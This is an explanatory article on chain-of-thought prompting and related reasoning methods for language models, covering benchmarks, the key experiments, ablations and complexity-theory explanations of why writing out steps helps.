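# Chain-of-thought, tree, graph and program-aided reasoning: what each adds and where the gains fail

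## Language models, prompts and the benchmarks used to test reasoning

Chain-of-thought reasoning means having a language model write out intermediate steps before it gives its final answer. For example, if someone asks what seven $12 tickets cost after a $10 discount, the model first writes that seven tickets cost $84, then that the discount leaves $74. Since 2022, researchers have built several methods on this idea. One samples many solutions and returns the most common answer. Others search over unfinished solutions, merge partial results, or pass the arithmetic to a computer program.

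These methods can raise test scores a great deal, but they can also leave them unchanged or lower them. The published numbers are easy to misread without some idea of how a language model generates text and how researchers test it.

### How a model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. Software then picks one token, appends it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the model. This repeats until the model produces an end marker or reaches a length limit.

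A language model generates a chain of thought the same way it generates any other text. *The Periodic Table of LLM Reasoning* (Anand, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 300 papers, describes reasoning in these models as repeated next-token prediction. The model computes each new token from the question and the steps it has already written. Each token needs its own pass through the model, so a 200-token solution takes about 200 passes, while a one-token answer takes one. Researchers therefore usually measure computation in tokens.

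A decoding method is the rule for picking the next token from the model's probabilities. The simplest is greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. In an example from *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023), greedy decoding picks "coffee" after the words "I start a pot of". The alternative is sampling, which draws a token at random according to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) compares sampling to throwing a dart at a line of length one, where each token has a segment as long as its probability.

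A setting called the temperature, T, resizes the pieces before the throw. It replaces each probability $p_i$ with

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

If three tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% at temperature T = 1, they have probabilities of about 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, and about 47%, 33% and 19% at T = 2. As T approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding, and as T rises without limit, all tokens become equally likely. Changing T alters only the spread of the probabilities; the model's knowledge stays the same, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

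Temperature matters for any method that compares several solutions to one question, because at temperature zero every solution would be the same. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) tested different temperatures and chose T = 0 for generating one solution per problem and T = 0.7 for generating 100.

### Prompts

A prompt is the text a person gives the model to continue. A zero-shot prompt contains the question, perhaps with an instruction, but no solved examples. A few-shot prompt puts several solved examples, called exemplars, before the question. The exemplars serve only as text to imitate and do not change the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training.

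In *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) used both zero-shot and few-shot prompts on a multiple-choice test. The few-shot prompt named the subject, gave up to five example questions with the correct letter filled in, and ended with the new question and the word "Answer:". The researchers took the model's answer to be whichever of the tokens A, B, C and D it gave the highest probability. The largest version of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, scored about 37.7% zero-shot and 43.9% few-shot, compared with 25% for guessing.

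The difference of 6.2 percentage points is a gain, which means accuracy with a method minus accuracy with a baseline. Every reported gain needs a stated baseline, because the same few-shot score is also 18.9 points above guessing.

The letters in that experiment are direct answers, with no written steps before them, because the procedure scores only a single token. Chain-of-thought prompting gets the model to write out steps before it answers, usually by giving it exemplars that show the working as well as the answer.

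### The benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Seven of them turn up again and again in this literature.

- GSM8K contains 8,500 school word problems, which Cobbe and colleagues had human writers compose. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school pupil should manage all of them.
- MATH is much harder. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset*, collected 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions, in seven subjects and at five levels of difficulty. Many recent papers use a subset of 500, MATH-500.
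- MMLU is the multiple-choice test described above. Its 15,908 questions cover 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to law and medicine, and many of them call more for knowledge than for working.
- BIG-Bench Hard consists of 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200. Its makers kept tasks on which the best reported model had not beaten the average human rater, according to *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023). Some are close to computer science (evaluating a true-or-false expression), others to everyday language (working out a date).
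- StrategyQA has 2,780 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to answer but do not mention the steps. Geva, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?*, measured 87% for people and about 66% for their best system.
- GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry, which experts wrote so that a web search would not help much. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives the human scores as 65% for experts in the field and 34% for skilled outsiders with web access. Most reports use its hardest 198 questions, GPQA Diamond.
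- Game of 24 is a number puzzle. The player gets four numbers and has to make 24 from them with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. From 2, 5, 8 and 11, for example, (11 − 5) × 8 ÷ 2 works.

In one GSM8K problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person gets. Four batches make 8 dozen, 8 dozen is 96, and 96 divided by 16 is 6. The problem gives every number except the size of a dozen, so most of the difficulty is in ordering the operations and carrying them out.

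The StrategyQA question "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" is difficult in a different way. It takes almost no calculation, but the model has to work out that it should compare Aristotle's lifetime with the date the laptop was invented, and it has to know both dates. If the question asked whether Aristotle was alive when the laptop was invented, the wording would reveal this step. Methods that help with the problem about Beth's cookies may not help here.

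Benchmarks also contain mistakes. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems have serious errors, but one of the three sample problems printed in their paper has such an error. In that problem, six people at a party start with 36 sodas and together drink 9, 8 and 5 of them, which leaves 14. The printed answer is 11 because the worked solution adds an extra 3 to the number drunk. A model that answers a problem like this correctly is marked wrong.

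### Which benchmarks are nearly solved

When Hendrycks and colleagues released the MATH benchmark in 2021, language models scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. On 20 of the problems, a student who disliked mathematics scored 40% and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad scored 90%. The researchers calculated that, if the trend at the time continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to reach 40%, which they called impractical. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) lists the five best scores on MATH-500, which range from 98.2% to 99.2%.

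Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated when the leading models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest observed. By this definition, 29 of the 60 benchmarks they studied show high or very high saturation.

MMLU is nearly solved too. Frontier models now routinely exceed 90%, according to *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), slightly above the 89.8% that the benchmark's creators estimated for human experts. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found no reported MMLU or MATH-500 scores for the four frontier models they checked in August 2026. GPQA Diamond stayed difficult for longer. GPT-4 scored 39% when the test came out, and the best result by September 2026 was 95.45%, according to Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a public leaderboard that no longer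 adds new models.

Kazemi, Fatemi and colleagues (2025), in *BIG-Bench Extra Hard*, consider BIG-Bench Hard saturated because the leading models had passed 90% by early 2025. They add that some tasks were easier than they looked. Eight of the 23 have only two possible answers, and in a task about recognising drawn shapes, three line commands always mean a triangle. Akhtar and colleagues consider the benchmark unsaturated, but their index measures the spread among the top scores, and the height of those scores matters more for measuring what a prompt adds.

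Kazemi and colleagues wrote a harder replacement for each task. On the new set, the best general-purpose model averaged 9.8% and the best reasoning model 44.8%. These averages are harmonic means, which a few very low task scores can pull down sharply.

GSM8K also belongs in the nearly solved group, since a model that gets 98% of competition problems right has little room to improve on grade-school word problems. StrategyQA and Game of 24 are not among the 60 benchmarks in the saturation study.

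If a model already gets 95% of a benchmark right with direct answers, written reasoning can add at most 5 points. Large gains on GSM8K or MATH therefore tend to come from older and weaker models, and they are better evidence about those models than about current ones. Questions from old benchmarks also leak into the text that models are trained on, a problem Akhtar and colleagues flag in MATH-500. A model that has memorized an answer can give it without working through the steps.

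### A short history

Researchers first used worked solutions as training material. In 2017 Ling and colleagues released about 100,000 mathematics problems with solutions in ordinary language, so models could learn from the steps as well as the answers. In 2021 Nye and colleagues had models write their own intermediate computations on a "scratchpad" before giving the result, mostly for tasks about computer programs.

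Two results from 2021 differ on whether writing out a solution makes a model's final answer more accurate. Cobbe and colleagues trained a 6-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and got 20.6% accuracy when it wrote out its solutions, but only 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer alone. On MATH, Hendrycks and colleagues found that writing a solution first made the final answers less accurate. The difficulty of the problems is the obvious explanation, since a model that cannot produce a sound solution gets little help from its own attempt. But the two teams also used different models and training, so the comparison does not settle the question.

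Wei and colleagues put the reasoning steps in the prompt in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), so a few examples could do what had previously required a training set. They guessed that this would help most when large models were given hard multi-step problems on which increasing model size had brought little improvement, and did not expect it to help everywhere.

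Variants followed within months, and *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) surveys the first of them. Kojima and colleagues replaced the examples in the prompt with the phrase "Let's think step by step". Wang and colleagues sampled many chains and kept the most frequent answer, a method called self-consistency. Program-aided methods appeared late in 2022. In these, the model writes its reasoning as code, which a computer then runs.

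Tree of thoughts, introduced in 2023, let a system try several continuations of a partial solution, score them and go back when one failed. Graph of thoughts, from the same year, also let it merge several partial results into one. From late 2024, reasoning models wrote a long chain of thought without any special prompt, because developers had trained them to do so, usually by reinforcement learning.

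*Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) describes a method for predicting how a new model will do on hard questions from the text it writes while solving easy ones, using slightly older models for comparison. The change between late 2024 and early 2025 was abrupt enough that the method, using models from late 2024 for comparison, underestimated the reasoning models of early 2025.

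### Four things a method can add

Under their various names, these methods add four things to a direct answer.

1. Writing steps: the model produces intermediate text before the answer.
2. Sampling more than once: the system generates several solutions to the same question, so that one bad draw does not decide the result.
3. Organising and scoring partial results: an evaluator, which may be a model, a program or a person, judges pieces of work, and the system decides which to extend, drop or merge.
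4. Handing work to an outside program: a calculator, a code interpreter or some other tool does part of the job.

Most systems combine several of these. The one that Cobbe and colleagues built in 2021 wrote its solutions out in full and used a calculator for arithmetic. It sampled 100 solutions per problem, and a second model, the verifier, scored the finished solutions so that the system could return the best. (Trees and graphs apply the same sort of scoring to unfinished solutions.) The researchers found that verification helped about as much as making the model 30 times larger. That gain comes from sampling and scoring together, and the two depend on each other. With the smaller verifier, accuracy rose as the number of solutions grew to 400 and then began to fall, apparently because a larger set is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

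Anand and colleagues warn that improvements credited to better reasoning may come from the prompt, the verifier, retrieved documents or quirks of the benchmark. Suppose a tree search beats a single chain of thought by 20 points while generating fifty times as many tokens. Some of that gain may come from the tree and some from the extra attempts. Separating the two requires a compute-matched comparison, in which the simpler method gets the same budget of tokens, calls or dollars and can use it to run more chains.

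## Chain-of-thought prompting and the first experiments

An ordinary few-shot prompt contains example questions with their answers, followed by a new question. Chain-of-thought prompting inserts reasoning steps between each example question and its answer, and changes nothing else. Language models tend to continue the pattern of a text, so the model writes steps for the new question before its answer.

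The best-known example comes from *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, the 2022 paper that introduced the method. The model has to work out how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. The prompt contains one exemplar, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3. When the exemplar gives only the answer, 11, the model answers that the cafeteria has 27 apples. When the exemplar first explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6 balls and that 5 + 6 = 11, the model writes that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct.

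When the model writes out its steps, it does the subtraction first and writes down the 3. That 3 is then part of the text it reads when it produces the answer, so only one addition remains. Without steps, it has to do both operations before it writes the answer.

### Getting steps without examples

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got a model to write reasoning steps without exemplars by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question.

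Zero-shot chain-of-thought calls the model twice. The first prompt is the question followed by "Let's think step by step", and the model continues with its reasoning. The second prompt repeats the first, adds the model's reasoning, and ends with "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". A program then takes the first number the model writes. Few-shot prompts don't need the second call, because their exemplars all end with "The answer is" and the model copies that format.

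The main tests used text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Adding a five-word phrase to the prompt raised accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of 600 multi-step arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight exemplars with answers but no steps reached only 33.8% and 15.6%, while eight exemplars with steps reached 93.0% and 48.7%.

Accuracy on MultiArith depended heavily on the phrase added to the prompt. It was 77.3% with "First,", 57.5% with "Let's think", and 15.5% with "Abrakadabra!". With "Don't think. Just feel.", it was 18.8%, about the same as with no phrase.

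One of the largest gains in Kojima and colleagues' results has little to do with reasoning. On StrategyQA, accuracy rose from 12.7% for direct answers to 54.8% for answers with steps. But these are yes-or-no questions, so guessing should score about 50%, and the program probably could not find a usable answer in most of the direct outputs. When the researchers ended the prompt with a plain "The answer is" instead, direct answers scored 54.3% and answers with steps 52.3%. The same change barely reduced the gain on GSM8K. The researchers report no benefit on commonsense questions.

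On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, reasoning step by step lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%. Sometimes the model reasoned sensibly but did not settle on one option. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, it wrote about exercise, diet and sleep, then chose B, C and D. The expected answer was B, exercise.

### The original results

Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand and used them for four of their five arithmetic benchmarks. (The fifth was multiple-choice and got its own four.) They did not tune the wording. Their baseline was few-shot prompting with answers only, and they tested five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. These are the GSM8K scores, in percent:

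| Model | Parameters | Direct answers | With steps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.7 billion | 4.0 | 2.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 15.6 | 46.9 | +31.3 |
| Codex | not given | 19.7 | 63.1 | +43.4 |
| LaMDA | 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 | −1.6 |
| LaMDA | 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 | +2.5 |
| LaMDA | 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 | +7.8 |
| UL2 | 20 billion | 4.1 | 4.4 | +0.3 |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 | −0.8 |
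| PaLM | 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 | +20.3 |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 | +39.0 |

PaLM 540B drew attention by slightly beating the previous best score on GSM8K, 55%, with eight examples and no extra training. The earlier score came from a GPT-3 model that Cobbe and colleagues had trained on GSM8K and paired with a verifier.

Wei and colleagues concluded that the method only helps models of roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Their results support this only loosely. The method tripled the score of PaLM 62B, which is well below that size. They tested no GPT-3 model between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, so the threshold for that family could lie anywhere in that range. The smallest models did worse when prompted to write out steps. The researchers found that these models wrote fluent but illogical chains and often never reached an answer that a program could read. Later researchers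 have disputed whether large or small models gain more.

The gain from chain-of-thought prompting also depended heavily on how many steps a problem needed. On MultiArith, where problems take several steps, it raised PaLM 540B's accuracy from 42.2% to 94.7%. On SingleOp, where problems need only one operation, PaLM 540B scored 94.1% with and without it, while GPT-3 175B fell from 90.9% to 88.8% and Codex from 93.1% to 91.8%.

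Chain-of-thought prompting adds little on one-step problems, partly because a model that already scores 94% has little left to gain. But it also added only 3 points to LaMDA 137B on SingleOp, where the model started at 73.2% and had plenty of room to improve. Writing out a one-step problem doesn't break it into smaller pieces. On MultiArith, where problems take several steps, chain-of-thought prompting raised the same model from 7.6% to 44.9%.

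### Three ablations

An ablation removes part of a method to test whether that part matters. Wei and colleagues tried three, each meant to test a different explanation of the gain. The figures below are for LaMDA 137B, which scored 6.5% on GSM8K with direct answers and 14.3% with reasoning steps.

To test whether the steps help only because they produce an equation, the researchers had the model write just the equation before the answer. On GSM8K it scored 5.4%, slightly worse than with no steps, so the equation was not enough. An equation alone was nearly enough on SVAMP, a benchmark of simpler word problems, where direct answers scored 29.5%, equations 35.1% and full chains 36.7%.

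One of their examples suggests why reasoning in words matters. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping-pong game and 25% more in the next 20. When the model wrote out full steps, it found that he scored 5 points in the second half and 9 in total. When it wrote only an equation, it gave (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking a quarter of the minutes instead of a quarter of the points. It also miscalculated, because that expression equals 9, which happens to be the correct answer.

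A chain of thought gives the model more tokens, and therefore more computation, before it answers. To test whether that alone explains the gain, the researchers had the model replace the steps with dots, one for each character in the equation needed to solve the problem. The model scored 6.4%, about the same as when it answered directly. This rules out the idea that any extra tokens would produce the gain, at least for a model not trained to use them. But the rows of dots were shorter than most full chains, and later tests of filler tokens complicate this conclusion.

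To benefit from the exemplars, the model had to write its own reasoning before answering. Reading good reasoning in the prompt was not what helped. When the exemplars gave the answer first and the same reasoning steps afterwards, the model scored 6.1%, since steps written after an answer cannot affect it. If the exemplars simply reminded the model of relevant knowledge from its training, the position of the steps should not have mattered.

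These differences are small because LaMDA gained so little on GSM8K. They are much clearer on an artificial task, joining the last letters of two names ("Amy Brown" becomes "yn"). On that task, LaMDA scored 5.8% with direct answers, 77.5% with steps, 7.2% with dots and 0% with the steps after the answer.

### Reading the chains

A model can reach a correct answer through incorrect steps, so Wei and colleagues read 100 of LaMDA 137B's GSM8K solutions, 50 with right answers and 50 with wrong ones.

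Almost all the chains that led to right answers were sound. Two reached the answer by luck according to the main text, but only one according to the appendix. In the example printed there, a third of 36 penguins go swimming, another third go inside to eat, and the model has to work out how many are left. It calculated that 12 went swimming and 12 went inside, then stopped and answered 12, which happens to be the number left.

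We should expect a worse record elsewhere. A model is unlikely to reach the right number by accident, but it can easily guess the right option in a yes-or-no or multiple-choice question, and the researchers warn that lucky answers are much more common on such questions. LaMDA also solved only about one GSM8K problem in seven, so the 50 correct chains probably come mostly from the easier problems.

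They sorted the 50 wrong chains by what it would take to repair them:

- Four had only an arithmetic mistake. Asked about 3 rose bushes with 25 roses each and 8 thorns per rose, the model wrote 3 × 25 × 8 = 300, when the product is 600.
- Eight put a wrong number into an otherwise correct line of reasoning.
- Eleven left out one step.
- The other 27 needed substantial rewriting, nearly always because the model had misunderstood the problem.

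Running the model's equations through a calculator raised its accuracy by only about 3 points, so arithmetic was a fairly minor problem.

### What the exemplars have to contain

Wei and colleagues tested whether the gain depended on one particular set of exemplars. They had two more team members write reasoning steps for the same questions. They also tried a terser style and three sets of exemplars from GSM8K's training data, whose solutions crowd workers had written. With these prompts, LaMDA 137B scored between 11.1% and 17.6% on GSM8K, compared with 6.5% for direct answers.

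Results on some tasks depended more on who wrote the prompt. When the model had to say whether a coin was still heads up after several people either flipped it or left it alone, one writer's exemplars gave 99.6% accuracy and another's gave 71.4%. For reversing a list of five items, two co-authors could not write a prompt that worked, while a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly.

The exemplars also have to fit the task. When Kojima and colleagues used exemplars from CommonsenseQA on MultiArith's arithmetic problems, accuracy was 27.0%, compared with 78.7% for "Let's think step by step" with no exemplars.

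But the reasoning in the exemplars can be wrong. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the steps in all eight exemplars so that they made no sense, while seven of the eight final answers stayed correct. In one problem, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid steps are 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version finds that the sister has 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 10 + 35 = 45, and then subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

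They also tried irrelevant steps, in which the chocolate question got a solution about the length of somebody's hair, with different numbers. They tested these prompts on 800 GSM8K problems with several models, including text-davinci-002, its successor text-davinci-003, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM that Google had trained on step-by-step solutions. The accuracies, in percent, were:

| Exemplars | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | Flan-PaLM |
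|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Irrelevant steps | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

Wang, Min and colleagues report that prompts with invalid reasoning steps keep more than 80–90% of the performance of prompts with valid ones. This slightly overstates the effect of the invalid steps, because it is a share of total accuracy, and the model gets some answers right without any steps. For text-davinci-002, valid steps added 33.1 points over direct answers and invalid steps added 24.1, which is still 73% of the gain. The model did not copy the invalid reasoning, since its own steps were valid in almost every case where it answered correctly.

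Given irrelevant exemplars, text-davinci-002 wrote solutions that had nothing to do with the question in 15 of the 20 cases the researchers read. These exemplars also ended in wrong answers (21 instead of 39 for the chocolate question), so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of irrelevance. When only the words were irrelevant and the numbers and answers were right, accuracy was 32.8%.

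*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* reports a similar result on BIG-Bench Hard, where exemplars with illogical steps worked nearly as well as valid ones. But in *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (2024), inaccurate steps in the exemplars lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by 2.2% to 40.4%.

### Do exemplars teach a procedure?

Exemplars might help by teaching the model a procedure, or by getting it to use one it already learned in training.

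Wang, Min and colleagues favour the second explanation, and I think the arithmetic results mostly bear them out.

Bad exemplars did not make text-davinci-002 reason badly, as they should have if the model had learned its procedure from the prompt. Flan-PaLM, which had been trained on this kind of problem, scored the same whatever steps the exemplars contained. The prompt "Let's think step by step" also contains no procedure for a model to learn.

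Results from small models support the same conclusion. In the last-letter task, the exemplars spell out the whole procedure, and the model only has to repeat it with new names. PaLM 540B got nearly all of the two-word names right, but PaLM 8B got fewer than one in five, because the prompt could not give the smaller model an ability it lacked.

However, one would expect a model to know the procedure already for grade-school arithmetic more than for other tasks. Wang, Min and colleagues left out artificial tasks such as last letters and coin flips because the steps are too uniform for their changes to apply. Models are most likely to learn something from exemplars on those tasks, and the coin-flip and list-reversal results suggest that they do, perhaps because a model that can carry out each step may still need an example to find out which steps to take.

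Exemplars matter less for newer models. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen2.5, LLaMA 3 and other open models on GSM8K and MATH. Every prompt included an instruction to reason step by step, so the experiment measured what exemplars add to that instruction. Exemplars added essentially nothing for the stronger models, even when a more capable model had written them. Older models such as LLaMA2-7B, and very small ones such as LLaMA3.2-1B, still improved with exemplars.

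Cheng and colleagues also found a scoring error that had made exemplars look useful. Common evaluation software for GSM8K took the last number in the output as the answer, instead of the number the model had marked as final. Exemplars taught the models to end in the format the software required. Once the researchers corrected the scoring, prompts without exemplars scored higher than prompts with them.

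Exemplars can harm the performance of reasoning models. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a case where an exemplar and a new problem both contained the words "digits 1–8". The model copied the exemplar's method of splitting the digits into two groups, though the new problem was about divisibility by 22 and needed other checks.

### Making the breakdown explicit

In ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the model breaks the problem down as it goes along. Two later methods make this a separate job.

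In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou, Schärli and colleagues (2022) use exemplars to show the model how to split a problem into easier subproblems. The model then solves these in order, and each new prompt includes the answers so far. To join the last letters of "think, machine, learning", it first solves "think, machine", which gives "ke". It then adds the last letter of "learning" to get "keg". A longer list needs more steps, but each step still adds only one letter.

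Least-to-most prompting worked very well on SCAN, a benchmark in which the model turns commands into sequences of actions. For example, "look thrice after jump" becomes "jump, look, look, look". On a test of long sequences, Codex scored 16.2% with chain-of-thought prompting and 99.7% with least-to-most. Both methods used the same 14 exemplars for translating commands, and least-to-most used another 8 for splitting them into shorter ones.

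The improvement on GSM8K was slight, from 60.9% to 62.4%. Accuracy rose about 6 points on problems with five or more steps and fell about 2 points on two-step problems. The gain was smaller than on SCAN because word problems, unlike SCAN commands, don't all break down in much the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that the model could solve almost all of the GSM8K problems it had failed if a person first broke them down correctly. They add that exemplars for splitting arithmetic problems do not help with questions like "Did Aristotle use a laptop?", which need their own exemplars.

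Plan-and-solve prompting uses no exemplars. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Plan-and-Solve Prompting*, replaced "Let's think step by step" with an instruction to understand the problem, devise a plan, then carry it out step by step. This raised text-davinci-003's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.4% to 58.2%, about 24 more problems out of 1,319. A longer version, which also told the model to note the relevant numbers and calculate carefully, reached 59.3%. These gains are small compared with the effect wording can have. With another of their instructions, to list the variables first and then solve the problem, the model scored only 50.5%.

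Wang, Xu and colleagues also sorted the model's errors on 100 GSM8K problems. The model left out a step in 12 problems with "Let's think step by step" and in 7 with the longer plan-and-solve instruction. Calculation errors fell from 7 to 5. The most common error, misunderstanding the problem, occurred 27 times with either prompt.

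## Why writing out steps can change the answer

Nonsensical examples and the phrase "Let's think step by step" both raised accuracy without giving the model a method. Li, Liu and colleagues took this as a sign that writing steps helps in itself, whatever the prompt teaches (*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, 2024). They argue that it lets the model carry out more operations one after another.

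### The limit on a single pass

GPT-3, PaLM and nearly all later language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. In each layer, all token positions work at the same time, each collecting information from earlier positions and then doing a small calculation. One layer can therefore do a lot of work, but only the layers above it can use its results.

A language model's fixed number of layers limits how many operations in one pass can depend on each other. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, has 28 layers whether the question takes two operations or two hundred. The limit applies to the problem's serial depth, the number of steps that must come one after another because each needs the result of the last. Adding eight numbers takes seven additions, but the serial depth is only three, because a parallel computer can add four pairs at once, then the four sums in two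 pairs, then the last two sums.

Writing out steps lets a model get around the fixed number of layers in a single pass. The model writes an intermediate result as a token, which becomes input to the next pass, where all the layers are available again. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the model's "effective depth", which grows in proportion to the length of the chain.

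### A ball under one of five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row with a ball under cup 2. Someone swaps the cups in positions 2 and 5, then 1 and 3, then 5 and 4, then 4 and 1, then 3 and 2, then 1 and 5. A model that writes the ball's position after each swap writes 5, 5, 4, 1, 1, 5. It needs only the previous number and one swap to work out each new number, so later swaps are no harder than the first.

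A model that answers at once has to deal with every swap inside one pass. It does have a shortcut. It can merge the swaps in pairs, treating each pair as a single rearrangement of all five cups, then merge the pairs into fours, and so on. In principle this handles 1,000 swaps in about ten rounds. But the number of rounds still grows with the number of swaps, while the number of layers stays the same. Most complexity theorists believe that no method for five cups avoids this growth. (For four cups or fewer, one does.)

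Li and colleagues trained small transformers on a general version of this puzzle, in which each move can rearrange all five items. Without steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, the same as guessing. When the models wrote the running result after each move, they solved the task.

The researchers also trained some models to predict the running results but didn't feed those results back in as input. These models saw the same information in training and still failed, so the benefit came from feeding the results back.

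### What the theorems prove

Complexity theory classifies problems by how the work needed to solve them grows with the length of the input, n. The most relevant class here is TC⁰, which contains the problems that circuits of simple logic gates can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of n. Roughly, these are the problems that can be solved quickly by doing many steps in parallel.

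Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how a transformer's power depends on the number of steps it may write. Li and colleagues proved similar results for a slightly different model. Together they give this picture:

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
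| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Also anything a finite-state machine can track, including the five cups |
| Up to some fixed power of n | All problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |

Li and colleagues explain that the ten steps in the second row, for an input of 1,000 tokens, add little because a parallel circuit can try every possible chain of steps at once. If each step is a yes or a no, only 1,024 chains of ten steps exist, and the circuit can keep the one in which every step follows from those before it. Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete reasoning problem on which so few steps would help.

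Their general result sandwiches the transformer between two ordinary computers:

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t(n)^2 + n^2)$$

CoT(t(n)) stands for the problems a transformer can solve with t(n) written steps, and TIME(t(n)) for those a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in about t(n) steps. The tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. On the left, the transformer simulates the machine by writing one token per machine step. The squares on the right appear when the machine simulates the transformer, because each new token depends on all the earlier ones.

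Feng and colleagues proved a version for school mathematics. No transformer with a fixed number of layers can evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length directly, or solve every system of linear equations, unless its size grows faster than any power of the input length. Yet a five-layer transformer of fixed width can evaluate the expressions if it writes them out again after each simplification, and four layers are enough for the equations. (To keep the proofs simple, the researchers used whole numbers that wrap around after a prime.)

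Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026), in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, proved that allowing a slightly longer chain always makes some new problem solvable. For an input of length n, raising the limit from about n steps to about n^1.01 is enough. Their proof does not cover limits below n steps.

All these results assume that the numbers inside the model have limited precision, which is realistic. Merrill and Sabharwal's constructions also use idealised attention, which spreads evenly over some tokens and ignores the rest, and slightly change how layers rescale their inputs. The claims about what transformers cannot do without steps depend on TC⁰ being smaller than NC¹, a class that includes the five-cup problem. Most theorists accept this assumption, and Le and colleagues do not need it.

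### What the theorems leave open

These theorems are about what some setting of a transformer's weights could compute, but training may never find that setting. Feng and colleagues found that small transformers learned to solve the tasks with steps, while accuracy without steps mostly stayed below 60%. However, the researchers supplied the right steps in training. A model trained on general text has to come up with suitable steps itself, and the theorems give no reason to expect that it will.

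The impossibility results also apply only to sufficiently long inputs, and the required length can be enormous. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, calculated that length for a related theorem by Chen, Peng and Wu. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the theorem guarantees failure only when the prompt has about 10 to the power of 10^34.4 tokens. A GSM8K problem fits in a few hundred tokens and takes two to eight operations, so the theorems don't rule out a 28-layer model answering it directly.

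So the theorems alone cannot explain the gains on GSM8K. But they identify a bottleneck that trained models may reach much earlier than the mathematics requires.

### Feeding results back without words

The serial argument depends on the model feeding the results of one round of computation into the next, but those results do not have to be text. In latent reasoning, the model passes on its internal numbers without turning them into tokens.

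*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) represents a problem as a graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries a result to a later operation. A written chain handles one node at a time, so the number of steps grows with the number of nodes. Latent reasoning can handle a whole level of the graph at once, so it needs only as many rounds as there are operations on the longest path. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes seven written steps or three latent rounds.

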